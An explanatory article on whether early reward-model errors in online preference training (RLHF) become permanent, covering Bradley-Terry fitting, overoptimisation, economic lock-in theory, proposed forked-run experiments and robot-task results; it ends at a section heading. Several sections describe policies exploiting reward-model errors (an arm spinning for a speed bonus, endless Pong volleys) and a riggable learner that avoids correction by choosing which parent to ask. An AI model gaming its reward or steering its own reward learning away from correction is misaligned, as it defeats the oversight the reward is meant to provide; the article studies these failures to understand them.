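# Path dependence from early reward model errors in online preference-based training

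## How training on freshly collected preferences works

Online preference-based training teaches a machine-learning system a task that people can judge but cannot easily write down as a formula. People look at two samples of the system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second, learned component turns their choices into a numerical score. The system practises until it scores higher, and people then compare samples of its new behaviour. Engineers have used the method on simulated robots and video games, but its main use is on chatbots, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the scores shape the behaviour that people compare next, an early mistake in the scores may affect the later comparisons that should correct it.

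### Turning choices into a reward

The policy is the system being trained, a rule that gives each possible action or response a probability. A robot's policy maps sensor readings to joint movements, and a language model's policy maps a prompt to probabilities for possible answers. The reward model, in practice a neural network, scores behaviour. It learns from comparisons, each recording two behaviours and which one a person preferred. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, although marks out of ten would carry more information.

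A reward is a number and a choice is not, so something has to link the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It takes the chance of preferring A to B to be the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

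To fit the reward model, an optimiser adjusts its weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log P(winner preferred to loser)

and training lowers the total over all comparisons. If the person in the example picks A, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap a little. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the gap the other way about 2.7 times as hard. Neither choice says anything directly about some third behaviour C. Whatever reward C gets comes from the way the network happens to generalise.

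### One cycle with a simulated robot

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied this idea to deep neural networks. In one of their tasks, contractors had to teach Hopper, a jointed robot in a physics simulator, to move to the right.

Hopper's policy begins with random weights, so at first it moves erratically. The software cuts recordings of this movement into clips of one to two seconds and shows them to a contractor in pairs. The contractor takes three to five seconds to pick the clip in which better things happen, declare a tie, or mark the two as impossible to compare. The reward model predicts a reward for every moment of each clip, and the sum for each clip goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. After the reward model is trained on the new comparisons, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the predicted reward. Hopper now moves a little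 differently, and the next clips show the new movement. In the actual system these steps ran in parallel, and a query selection rule favoured pairs for which the predictions of several copies of the reward model differed.

Policies trained with 700 human labels per task performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward function across eight simulated robotics tasks. The simulated Hopper robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

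The paper's appendix describes some precautions. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of all comparisons from the untrained policy at the start. For Atari games, they trained the reward model for 200 passes before letting the policy learn, in order "to reduce the likelihood of irreversibly learning a bad policy". They also kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that old comparisons would not outweigh new ones. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, they had dropped the first 2,500. The worry about early mistakes is as old as the modern form of the method, but the paper reports no run without the pretraining, so it doesn't show whether the danger was real.

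### One cycle with a language model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version from Google DeepMind. The policy is a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions by imitating examples. In each cycle, it writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. In the simplest online version, a simulated judge then chooses between two answers picked at random from each set of 16. The simulator uses a much larger reward model fitted to real human feedback. It converts that model's scores for the two answers into a Bradley-Terry probability and draws a choice at random according to that probability.

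The 64 choices produce one small update to the reward model, and then the software updates the policy. For each pair of answers, it takes the reward model's probability that the first beats the second and subtracts one half. A positive result makes the policy more likely to give the first answer in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The software does this for the pairs that went to the judge, for the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers, and for further pairs on 64 new prompts that no judge sees. The 64 labels therefore lead to 512 signals, all computed from the reward model. Getting this many signals from so few labels makes the method affordable, but it also makes an error in the reward model matter much more than an error in a single label.

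### The penalty for straying

A policy that pursued the reward model's score without restraint could end up producing gibberish that happens to score well. Language-model training therefore usually charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI application of the loop to language models, used this objective:

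maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price. The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(η · r(x, y)) / Z(x), with η = 1/β

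Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, so the best policy is the reference policy reweighted towards high rewards. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy gives the higher-reward answer 2.7 times as often as the other at η = 1, and 148 times as often at η = 5.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, point out that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the solution cannot raise or lower any answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(η). An answer that the reward model wrongly scores at zero therefore still appears occasionally, so people can prefer it and training can recover from the mistake. At η = 1 the answer keeps at least 37% of its original frequency, but at η = 10 the guarantee falls to about 1/22,000 of that frequency.

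In practice, training departs from the formula. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) set β to 0.001, which makes η 1,000, and said the penalty might be unnecessary. Asghari and colleagues penalise distance from a running average of the policy's own recent weights, so the reference changes during training. The 2017 robots were trained without a reference policy.

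### Offline, iterated and online collection

In offline training, every comparison comes from a fixed source, typically the starting policy. Engineers fit the reward model once and then train the policy against it. In iterated training, they repeat both steps in a few large rounds, each with new comparisons from the latest policy. In fully online training, the reward model and the policy both change after every small batch.

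Asghari and colleagues ran all three. Their iterated version collects 25,600 comparisons per round, then restarts both the reward model and the policy from their initial weights and trains them on all the data gathered so far, so an early mistake can affect later rounds only through the data that an earlier policy produced. Their online version never restarts, so an early mistake can also persist in the weights.

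Researchers use the term "online" loosely. The Anthropic paper calls its method "iterated online RLHF" although it trains new models each round, and Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, concede that batched methods are, strictly speaking, only "partially online". Ziegler and colleagues tried a fully online method but recommended batches instead, because a bug in any one part broke the whole process and they often found lapses in labelling quality only after training had finished.

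### Why fresh labels became the remedy

Training changes the policy, so a reward model that learned from the behaviour of an earlier policy has to score the behaviour of a later one. This mismatch is called distribution shift. Christiano and colleagues tested its effect by gathering all their comparisons at the start of training. The labels came from the true reward function, so human error played no part, but performance was still poor. In the video game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. This is probably because a beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball, so a reward model learns a lot about missing and little about scoring from early clips. The paper reports no run in which labelling resumed after the long volleys appeared, which would have tested whether the policies could recover.

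Coverage is the extent to which the labelled comparisons include the behaviours that the reward model will be used to judge. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with two rooms, where the true reward is for staying in the inner one. The policy that supplied the comparisons mostly stayed inside, so the data included little from the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave places there spuriously high rewards. That policy still did well, but when the researchers froze the reward model and trained new policies on it from scratch, many pursued the spurious rewards and earned almost no true reward.

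Overoptimisation happens when a policy learns to exploit such errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime in which raising the reward model's score strictly lowers the true reward. The best-known measurements come from a 2023 simulation in which a fixed gold reward model stood in for human judges. Gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined. The Anthropic researchers saw a related pattern in human data. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed at first, but the held-out model's scores were lower later in training.

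They blamed a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers. To collect more, they trained the best policy they could, had people compare its answers, added those comparisons to the old ones, retrained, and repeated the process. In a controlled test, they trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons, about 44,000 each, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the one whose data included answers from later policies. However, reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a policy gives, so each round of fresh data risks being less varied than the last. To offset this, they collected comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once.

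The 2019 evidence is more mixed. Labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' final evaluation preferred the online version's summaries about two-thirds of the time. Online and offline training did equally well at continuing a story in a cheerful or vivid style, perhaps because this simpler task needed so little data.

Kim and colleagues have since given a theoretical reason to expect gains. They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. They measure coverage by a constant C, which is large when the current policy seldom produces the kinds of variation found in the ideal policy's answers. In their worst case, offline training needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reduce the error to ε, whereas sampling from the updated policy needs about C · log(1/ε), because each round improves the coverage of the next. The result assumes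 that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that every batch exceeds a threshold set by C. Training with few labels begins below that threshold, so the theorem gives no guarantee there.

### How companies collect preferences now

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a commercial training loop in unusual detail. Between January 2024 and September 2025, Meta went through 15 versions of the model behind its social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, staff sampled conversations, annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, and engineers fitted new Bradley-Terry reward models before training the next version. The replies came from a pool of models or from prompted rewrites. Engineers filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji count to keep the reward model from learning that longer is better.

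Companies that buy labels work at a similar pace. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes a typical contract as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and says a smaller contract costs around $500,000. The comparisons count as "on-policy" if they come from the current family of models, which is a looser standard than the theory assumes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a cheaper alternative to full-time annotators, which is to show users two answers and have them click the better one. Outsiders know little about how the leading laboratories combine these two sources. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

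Many teams collect no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, generates fresh answers from its policy throughout training but scores them with a downloaded, ready-made reward model, so nothing in the loop can correct the reward model. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared DPO on a fixed set of answers with DPO on continually refreshed ones, using the same frozen reward model for both. The fixed set produced a lasting gain of about 0.6 over the baseline, while with refreshed answers the policy stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes this failure to the policy exploiting features that the reward model overvalued.

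## What it means for an early mistake to become permanent

The first few hundred comparisons used to train the reward model depend partly on luck, including which answers the policy happened to produce and how the judges happened to decide close cases. Training is path-dependent if that luck still affects the quality of the finished policy after many more labels. Economists developed the idea of path dependence in the 1980s to explain how one technology displaces another.

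### Where the terms come from

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can strongly influence where it ends. Arthur modeled the idea mathematically in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and a journal article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

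In the model, people adopt technology A or technology B one at a time and never switch. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful to everyone as more people adopt it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives an example in which someone who prefers A initially gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, someone who prefers B gets the reverse, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. At first everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead rises and falls at random. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, and everyone adopts A from then on. Arthur called this lock-in. Which technology wins depends on the order in which the early adopters arrived.

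Arthur also tried the opposite assumption, that a technology becomes less attractive with use, as hydroelectric power does when the best dam sites run out. People then choose the technology that is behind, and the market settles at an even split whatever the early order. The 1983 paper calls a process "ergodic" if the difference between A's market shares in two histories with different accidents goes to zero with probability one. Early accidents in such a process have no lasting effect on market share.

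The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, but B improves faster and would overtake A after 30 adoptions. Everyone still picks A, because its payoff is higher each time someone chooses and nobody will accept B's lower early payoffs to develop it. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, while B's would have been 31. Arthur attributed this to short-sighted choice and the lack of a market to induce anyone to explore. The counterpart in preference training is greedy data collection, which means sampling from whatever policy scores highest under the current reward model, with no deliberate exploration.

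The analogy is imperfect because adoption improves a technology in Arthur's model, whereas labelling an answer doesn't improve the answer. More labels on a favoured kind of answer may well reveal its faults and push the policy away from it, which is closer to the case where the effects of early accidents fade.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, shows the two possibilities with an urn that starts with one maroon ball and one brown one. In a Polya urn, each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, while in a balancing urn it goes back with one of the opposite colour. Suppose two copies of an urn differ only in the colour of the first draw. Their shares of maroon balls then differ by 33 percentage points, whichever kind of urn it is. As more balls are drawn, the average difference stays at 33 points forever in the Polya urn but falls to about 1.5 points after ten draws in the balancing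 urn. Early draws influence later ones in both urns, but they influence the long run only in the Polya urn.

Page also proves that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to matter in the long run. If one colour's advantage grows much faster than the other's, that colour wins regardless of the early draws. So a policy that produces more and more of whatever it has been rewarded for is not necessarily locked in.

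### The forked-run test

Arthur's criterion carries over to preference training as an experiment. Copy a run before its first label arrives, so that the two copies share the same starting policy, reward model, prompts, judge and settings. Give each copy its own first batch of, say, 200 comparisons, collected by the same procedure, so that only luck separates the batches. Then continue both runs under the same rules with the same number of further labels. The later comparisons will differ because the policies differ, and the test should include that effect. After N further labels, measure

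gap(N) = |J(π_N) − J(π′_N)|

where J is the average true reward of a policy, and π_N and π′_N are the two policies at that point. In a simulation, the gold reward can supply J. With human judges, it takes a large separate evaluation.

Two copies would drift apart even with identical first labels, because later sampling is random too. The experiment therefore needs several runs for each first batch. The variance of the final true reward then splits into two parts:

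Var(J) = Var(E[J | first labels]) + E[Var(J | first labels)]

The term Var(E[J | first labels]) is the part of the variance in J due to the early labels. Suppose there are two equally likely first batches, one leading to an average score of 70 and the other to an average of 60, and runs that share a batch vary with a standard deviation of 5. The variance between batches and the variance within a batch are then both 25, so the early labels account for half the total.

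In the nearest existing experiment, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025, *The Butterfly Effect*) copied a neural network during training, slightly perturbed one copy, and then trained both with the same random noise. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Pretrained networks, the usual starting point for language-model policies, were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Both copies learned from the same fixed data, however, so the experiment leaves out the feedback in online training, where the policy influences which comparisons are collected next.

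A forked run can end in three ways:

- The gap closes within the budget. The early mistake cost some labels and nothing else.
- The gap shrinks, but closing it would take more labels than anyone would buy. This is practical lock-in.
- With positive probability, the gap never closes, however many labels follow. This is lock-in.

How quickly the gap shrinks makes a large difference. Suppose the gap is 10 points after 1,000 labels. If it halves each time the number of labels quadruples, it reaches 1 point at 100,000 labels, but if it halves only with each tenfold increase, reaching 1 point takes about two million labels.

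The definition of lock-in includes "with positive probability" because most first batches may be harmless. If one batch in fifty leads to a permanent failure, an experiment with ten batches has an 82% chance of missing it. Random batches may also be a poor way to find out whether a bad resting point exists. Researchers could use a deliberately misleading batch to reach one that random batches would almost never reach, but this wouldn't show how often real training ends up there.

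No finite experiment can separate lock-in from practical lock-in, since a gap that stays flat throughout the experiment may start to close just after the last label. Only an argument about the mechanism can show that the gap will never close. Page recalls a theorem that a process's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on its history if the process has finitely many states and fixed rules, and can get from any state to any other. The theorem doesn't rule out lock-in for a training loop that keeps all its labels, because such a loop never returns to an earlier state. Even where the theorem applies, Page notes, the process may take so long to settle that the prediction is meaningless.

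### Errors that persist for other reasons

Many reward models stay wrong for reasons other than early mistakes. If every judge prefers long answers, both copies of a run will learn to write long answers, and they will be equally bad, so the gap between them will be zero. The same is true when a reward model cannot represent the true reward, for example when it scores computer code but cannot detect whether the code runs.

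*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) draws a related distinction for agents that observe only part of their situation and have to estimate the rest. Some of the reward model's error comes from having few labels, and some comes from mistaken estimates of the situation. More labels reduce the first kind of error but do not by themselves correct the estimates.

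A deficit that persists as labels are added is weak evidence of path dependence, because it can also come from what the labels express. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared two accounts of what people judge when they choose between clips. One is the total reward in each clip, as in the Hopper experiment, and the other is regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When simulated judges followed each account exactly, learning from regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size. An unlucky start did not cause this gap.

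*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports a result that is harder to classify. The researchers trained a reward model and a policy on an initial set of comparisons. They then sampled ten new trajectories from the latest policy, fine-tuned both networks on the enlarged dataset, and repeated this 50 times. The reward model's test error was very low, yet the policy still did badly by the true reward. This would be consistent with lock-in, but it would also happen if any set of early labels led the reward model to the same misleading feature. Forked runs could have distinguished between these explanations.

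*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies a different case, overoptimisation of a fixed reward model, where no later labels arrive to correct the error. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies what happens when the reward model is retrained in each of four rounds. Results improved when every round restarted the policy from its original weights, but when each round continued from the previous policy, the policy failed to recover after overoptimising in the second round. The study varied the training procedure and not the first labels, so it wasn't a forked-run test either. But it does show that whether early damage becomes permanent can depend on whether the policy is restarted between rounds.

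Ordinary variation between random seeds is easy to mistake for path dependence. Changing the seed usually changes the network's initial weights, the order of the prompts and the sampling of answers, so a difference between two seeds' final policies is weak evidence about the effect of the early labels. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a forum post on neural-network training in general, lists variance across runs separately from sensitivity to early interventions and leaves open whether the two occur together.

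### Accident and influence

An agent's behaviour can also distort its learning when the agent gains from the distortion. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to value. Whatever the parent says becomes the child's reward function. A child told "banker" would earn a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, while a child told "doctor" would earn a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the highest eventual reward will ask the mother.

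Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the agent's behaviour changes which reward function it can expect to learn. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ_h P(h | π) · E[R | h]

is the same for every policy π. The sum runs over complete histories h of actions and observations, and E[R | h] is the average reward function that the process assigns after history h.

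A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that it only uncovers facts about the world that the agent cannot change. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one uncovers such a fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is then unriggable, but the child can still influence it, because the choice of parent decides the result whenever the two disagree.

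That remaining influence can do harm. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

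In small grid-world simulations, riggable learning made the agent behave oddly. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked over to ask her before collecting the money and scored 9.5, when going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. This was worth 4.9 under its own equal mixture of the two reward functions, but −0.1 under the correct one.

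The agent that avoids its parents and a locked-in training run both leave a mistake uncorrected, but for different reasons. The agent's objective counts reward under whichever reward function it ends up with, so it can gain by avoiding a correction. In the training loops described earlier, each policy update raises the current reward model's score and gives no credit for changing the next reward model. Unlucky early labels can misdirect a policy trained this way even though nothing in its objective favours the misdirection.

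Learning can be riggable without making early mistakes permanent, and early mistakes can become permanent even when learning is unriggable. A child who always asks the mother ends up a banker in every run, so a forked-run test finds no gap, although the learning is riggable. A learner that updates correctly on honest evidence but only tries what currently looks best is unriggable, because no policy can shift what it expects to learn. Yet a few unlucky results may lead it to abandon the better option permanently.

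Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Online preference training fits that description, but a policy would have to take future reward models into account to exploit this. To prevent rigging, they propose defining the target by what the agent would have learned under some default policy. In preference training, this would mean using the comparisons that a default policy would have supplied, which is close to the offline collection that worked so badly in Pong. This would remove the policy's influence over its data, but also the main benefit of collecting data online.

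### Three hard cases

Suppose two forked runs end in equally good policies, but one writes its summaries as lists and the other writes them as paragraphs. The early labels have permanently affected style, but the gap in true reward is zero, so no mistake has become permanent. Puffert recounts that the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, two critics of the early work on lock-in, called this "first-degree" path dependence, where history determines the outcome without making it less efficient. Kwok and colleagues trained their networks to about equal performance, so the divergence they found was not a difference in quality. But policies with equal average reward can still fail on different prompts, such as arithmetic for one and medical questions for the other, so the test should measure the gap separately for each kind of prompt.

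A reward model can also be wrong only about behaviour that nobody produces. *RIME* (2024), a paper on robot learning from unreliable preferences, includes a theorem about reward errors on the situations and actions that a policy actually encounters. If the reward model's average error on these is at most δ, its average error about the policy's long-run value is at most δ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step leads to an average long-run value error of at most 1. The bound does not include errors about anything the policy never does, which suggests at first that such errors are harmless.

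But the theorem covers only the value of the current policy, not better policies that have never been tried. If the reward model scores an excellent but unseen kind of answer too low, the policy may never produce it, while another copy of the run does by chance. There is then a real gap between the two runs, even though every prediction about the first policy's own behaviour is correct. Such a wrong reward function is called a decoy when the action it scores highest earns exactly the reward it predicts. If the reward model instead scores an unseen bad answer too high, there is no gap as long as the policy doesn't produce that answer. The error may still do damage later, as it did when McKinney and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on a frozen reward model.

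Suppose an unlucky run catches up after ten times as many labels as a lucky one needed. By definition this isn't lock-in, but it may be practical lock-in, depending on the resources the extra labels require. With a simulated judge, ten times the labels may take only a few more hours of computing. For a company with one of the smaller contracts that Lambert describes, at around $500,000, it could mean spending $5 million. Liebowitz and Margolis similarly argued that an inferior outcome is not inefficient if fixing it would cost more than it is worth. A claim of practical lock-in therefore has to specify a budget, and the ratio of labels needed is more informative than calling a run "stuck". Stopping early can also mislead. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* sketches a network whose early features look permanent until a component that forms late in training wipes them out.

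### What the lock-in claim requires

The claim that an early reward model error can trap online training has several parts, which fit together like this:

lock-in requires: (an early error arises) AND (it shapes the data) AND (later labels never expose it OR the reward model keeps it despite them OR the policy does not follow the correction)

The claim is about a feedback loop, so the early error must affect the data collected later. A reward model might fit its first labels so closely that it learns poorly from later ones, a tendency of neural networks known as primacy bias. If this didn't change the later comparisons, it would be an ordinary training fault that could also occur with a fixed dataset.

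The three alternatives at the end come from the three steps that recovery requires. A label has to show that the reward model is wrong, the reward model has to change in response, and then the policy has to change. If any step fails, the loop does not recover. To show recovery, an experiment has to measure whether the correction improves the policy's true reward, since a more accurate reward model may still leave the policy unchanged.

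The failure also has to last. An error that disappears from the reward model after a thousand labels has only delayed recovery. Which step failed affects what a team can do about it. More labels of the same kind won't help if the policy never produces the answers that would expose the error, but a different query selection rule might. If the labels have corrected the reward model but the policy hasn't changed, restarting the policy may be enough.

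## Why a reward model is wrong when it has few labels

A reward model trained on few labels makes many errors, which have three sources. Some labels favour the worse behaviour by chance. Some behaviours appear in no comparison, so their scores are guesses. Some features correlate with good behaviour but are not what the judge cares about. Collecting more labels reduces the errors from chance fairly quickly, but is a much less reliable way to reduce the other two kinds.

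### Labels that go the wrong way

Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges sometimes pick the worse of two answers. If the true rewards differ by 1, a single label is wrong with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(1)) ≈ 0.269

Suppose three judges compare the same two answers independently and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if all three err or if exactly two do:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.019 + 0.159 = 0.178

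For any odd number n of labels, the formula is

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k labels are wrong. With 15 labels, the sum runs from 8 to 15 and comes to 2.7%. So the error rate falls from 27% with one label to 17.8% with three and 2.7% with 15.

Close pairs need far more labels. With a true gap of 0.2, a single label is wrong 45% of the time, and the majority of 15 labels is still wrong 35% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 2.7% takes about 370 labels. But misjudging a close pair does little harm, because the two answers are almost equally good.

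Few teams would pay for 15 labels on one pair. The reward model instead pools evidence from similar pairs, which averages out chance errors much as repeated labels on one pair would, as long as similar pairs keep arriving. *RIME* tested the effect of label errors in a set of simulated robot tasks by flipping a fixed share of otherwise correct labels. A walking robot trained on 500 labels scored 909 with 10% of them flipped and 493 with 30% flipped. Doubling the number of labels raised the score at 30% to 741. On a button-pressing task with 30% flipped, doubling the labels raised the success rate from 39% to 80%.

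Those runs used a filter that discards or reverses suspicious labels. Without it, the standard method reached only 431 and 22% on the same two tasks at the same error rate. Random flips are also harsher than Bradley-Terry errors, since they reverse the labels of obvious pairs as often as those of close ones. Still, a 30% error rate is plausible. When five students with no background in robotics judged a robot's attempted backflips, nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with a reward function that experts had written. These results don't isolate the effect of early label errors, because the errors were spread over the whole run.

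### Behaviour that appears in no comparison

The reward model extrapolates when it scores behaviour that no label covers, and the score depends on the network's starting weights as well as on how the network generalises.

A robot's reward model usually starts from random weights. *RIME* instead trains it, before any labels arrive, to give high scores to unfamiliar situations. On the walking task with 500 labels, 10% of them flipped, removing this step lowered the robot's average score from 909 to 688. Results varied a lot across the five runs, but the reward model's starting scores seem to matter when labels are scarce.

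A reward model for text starts from a pretrained language model, so its scores inherit that model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom".

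They then trained a Gemma reward model and a Llama reward model on the same roughly 77,000 comparisons with identical settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and then levelled off without closing. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 to overcome the difference, and even that wasn't enough with a third base model, Qwen. One-word answers are a narrow test, and neither leaning is necessarily a mistake. But the two reward models learned from the same comparisons, so the difference must have come from the base models.

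An inherited leaning can't make training path-dependent on its own, because both copies in a forked-run test start from the same base model and inherit the same leaning. But the leaning does determine how each reward model scores responses that its labels don't cover, and the early phase of any training run provides far fewer than 100,000 comparisons.

The most direct way to correct a score that the reward model has extrapolated is to collect labels on the behaviour it scored. A thousand more comparisons of behaviour the labels already cover may leave the score just as wrong.

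### Features that go along with good behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien et al., 2022) reports the main experiments on misleading features. Its simulated tasks include Reacher, in which a jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target; Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth; and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

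The researchers took an expert policy for each task and made it act at random some of the time, anywhere from never to always. This produced recordings that ranged from excellent to useless. They used the true reward function to label every possible pair of recordings without error, which gave 780 comparisons for 40 recordings, 7,140 for 120, and 52,326 for 324. They then fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained a new policy on it for a million steps. They also tested each reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings.

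| Task | Comparisons | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
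| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On Reacher with the most data, the bad policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the good one scored 3.4, so the policies had not simply failed to learn.

The arm had learned to fold up and spin. In the recordings, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on speed. This did little harm at the speeds in the recordings, but the policy could spin the arm far faster. If each unit of speed adds 0.02 to the score, the bonus is only 0.1 at a speed of 5, but it is 10 at a speed of 500, which may outweigh the rest of the score.

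The Feeding robot made a similar mistake with a feature that did matter. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further back instead of closer to the mouth. Moving back also brings the spoon closer until it reaches the mouth, but the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon goes past the patient's head. This error needed both a misleading feature and a gap in the data, since many recordings of the spoon approaching from behind the head would have exposed it.

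Tien and colleagues conclude that more data did not solve the problem on any of these tasks, which is fair for Reacher and Itch Scratching but less so for Feeding, where success rose from 6% to 60%. More data also largely removed the misidentification in HalfCheetah, a task where a two-legged robot has to run. The learned reward scored a poor policy above the expert with 780 comparisons, but with 52,326 it scored the expert higher. The new policy still ran badly, which the researchers attribute to the reinforcement learning. They attribute the better reward model to the task being simple, since the true reward is essentially forward speed and that was directly available to the reward model.

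Random labelling errors can worsen the effect of a misleading feature. In one test, the simulated judge made Bradley-Terry errors that mislabelled under 3% of the pairs. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the resulting policies did far worse, and adding more of these noisy comparisons seemed to hurt. So although more votes make the majority more likely to rank a particular pair correctly, a policy trained on the reward model may not benefit.

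### What happened when labelling continued

All of those reward models were fixed before policy training began, so their errors were never corrected during it. The paper's follow-up experiment continued labelling, adding ten new trajectories in each of 50 rounds, but still ended with very low test error and a poor policy. In each round, the researchers paired each new trajectory with every original one and with the other new ones, and labelled all the pairs. They then trained the existing reward model for 10 more passes and the existing policy for 100 more iterations.

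This is stronger evidence of persistence than it may look, because the labels probably had a chance to expose the mistake. The run added 500 new trajectories to an original set of at most 324. If the original set had all 324, each round added 3,240 comparisons between new and original trajectories and 45 among the new ones, or about 164,000 over the whole run. Many of these would have paired the policy's bad behaviour with an expert's good behaviour.

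The experiment doesn't show why the failure lasted. The reward model may have kept its original error, or it may have corrected that error and the policy then exploited another. Or the reward model may have improved while the policy, which was never restarted, kept its earlier behavior. Test error can't be used to tell which explanation is right, since it was low from the beginning.

The experiment also doesn't show that the early labels were to blame, because it never varied them. If anything, the main results suggest that they weren't. Reacher and Itch Scratching failed at every dataset size, and the spoon came from the front because of how the expert feeds people, which almost any batch of recordings would have shown.

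### Shortcuts in language reward models

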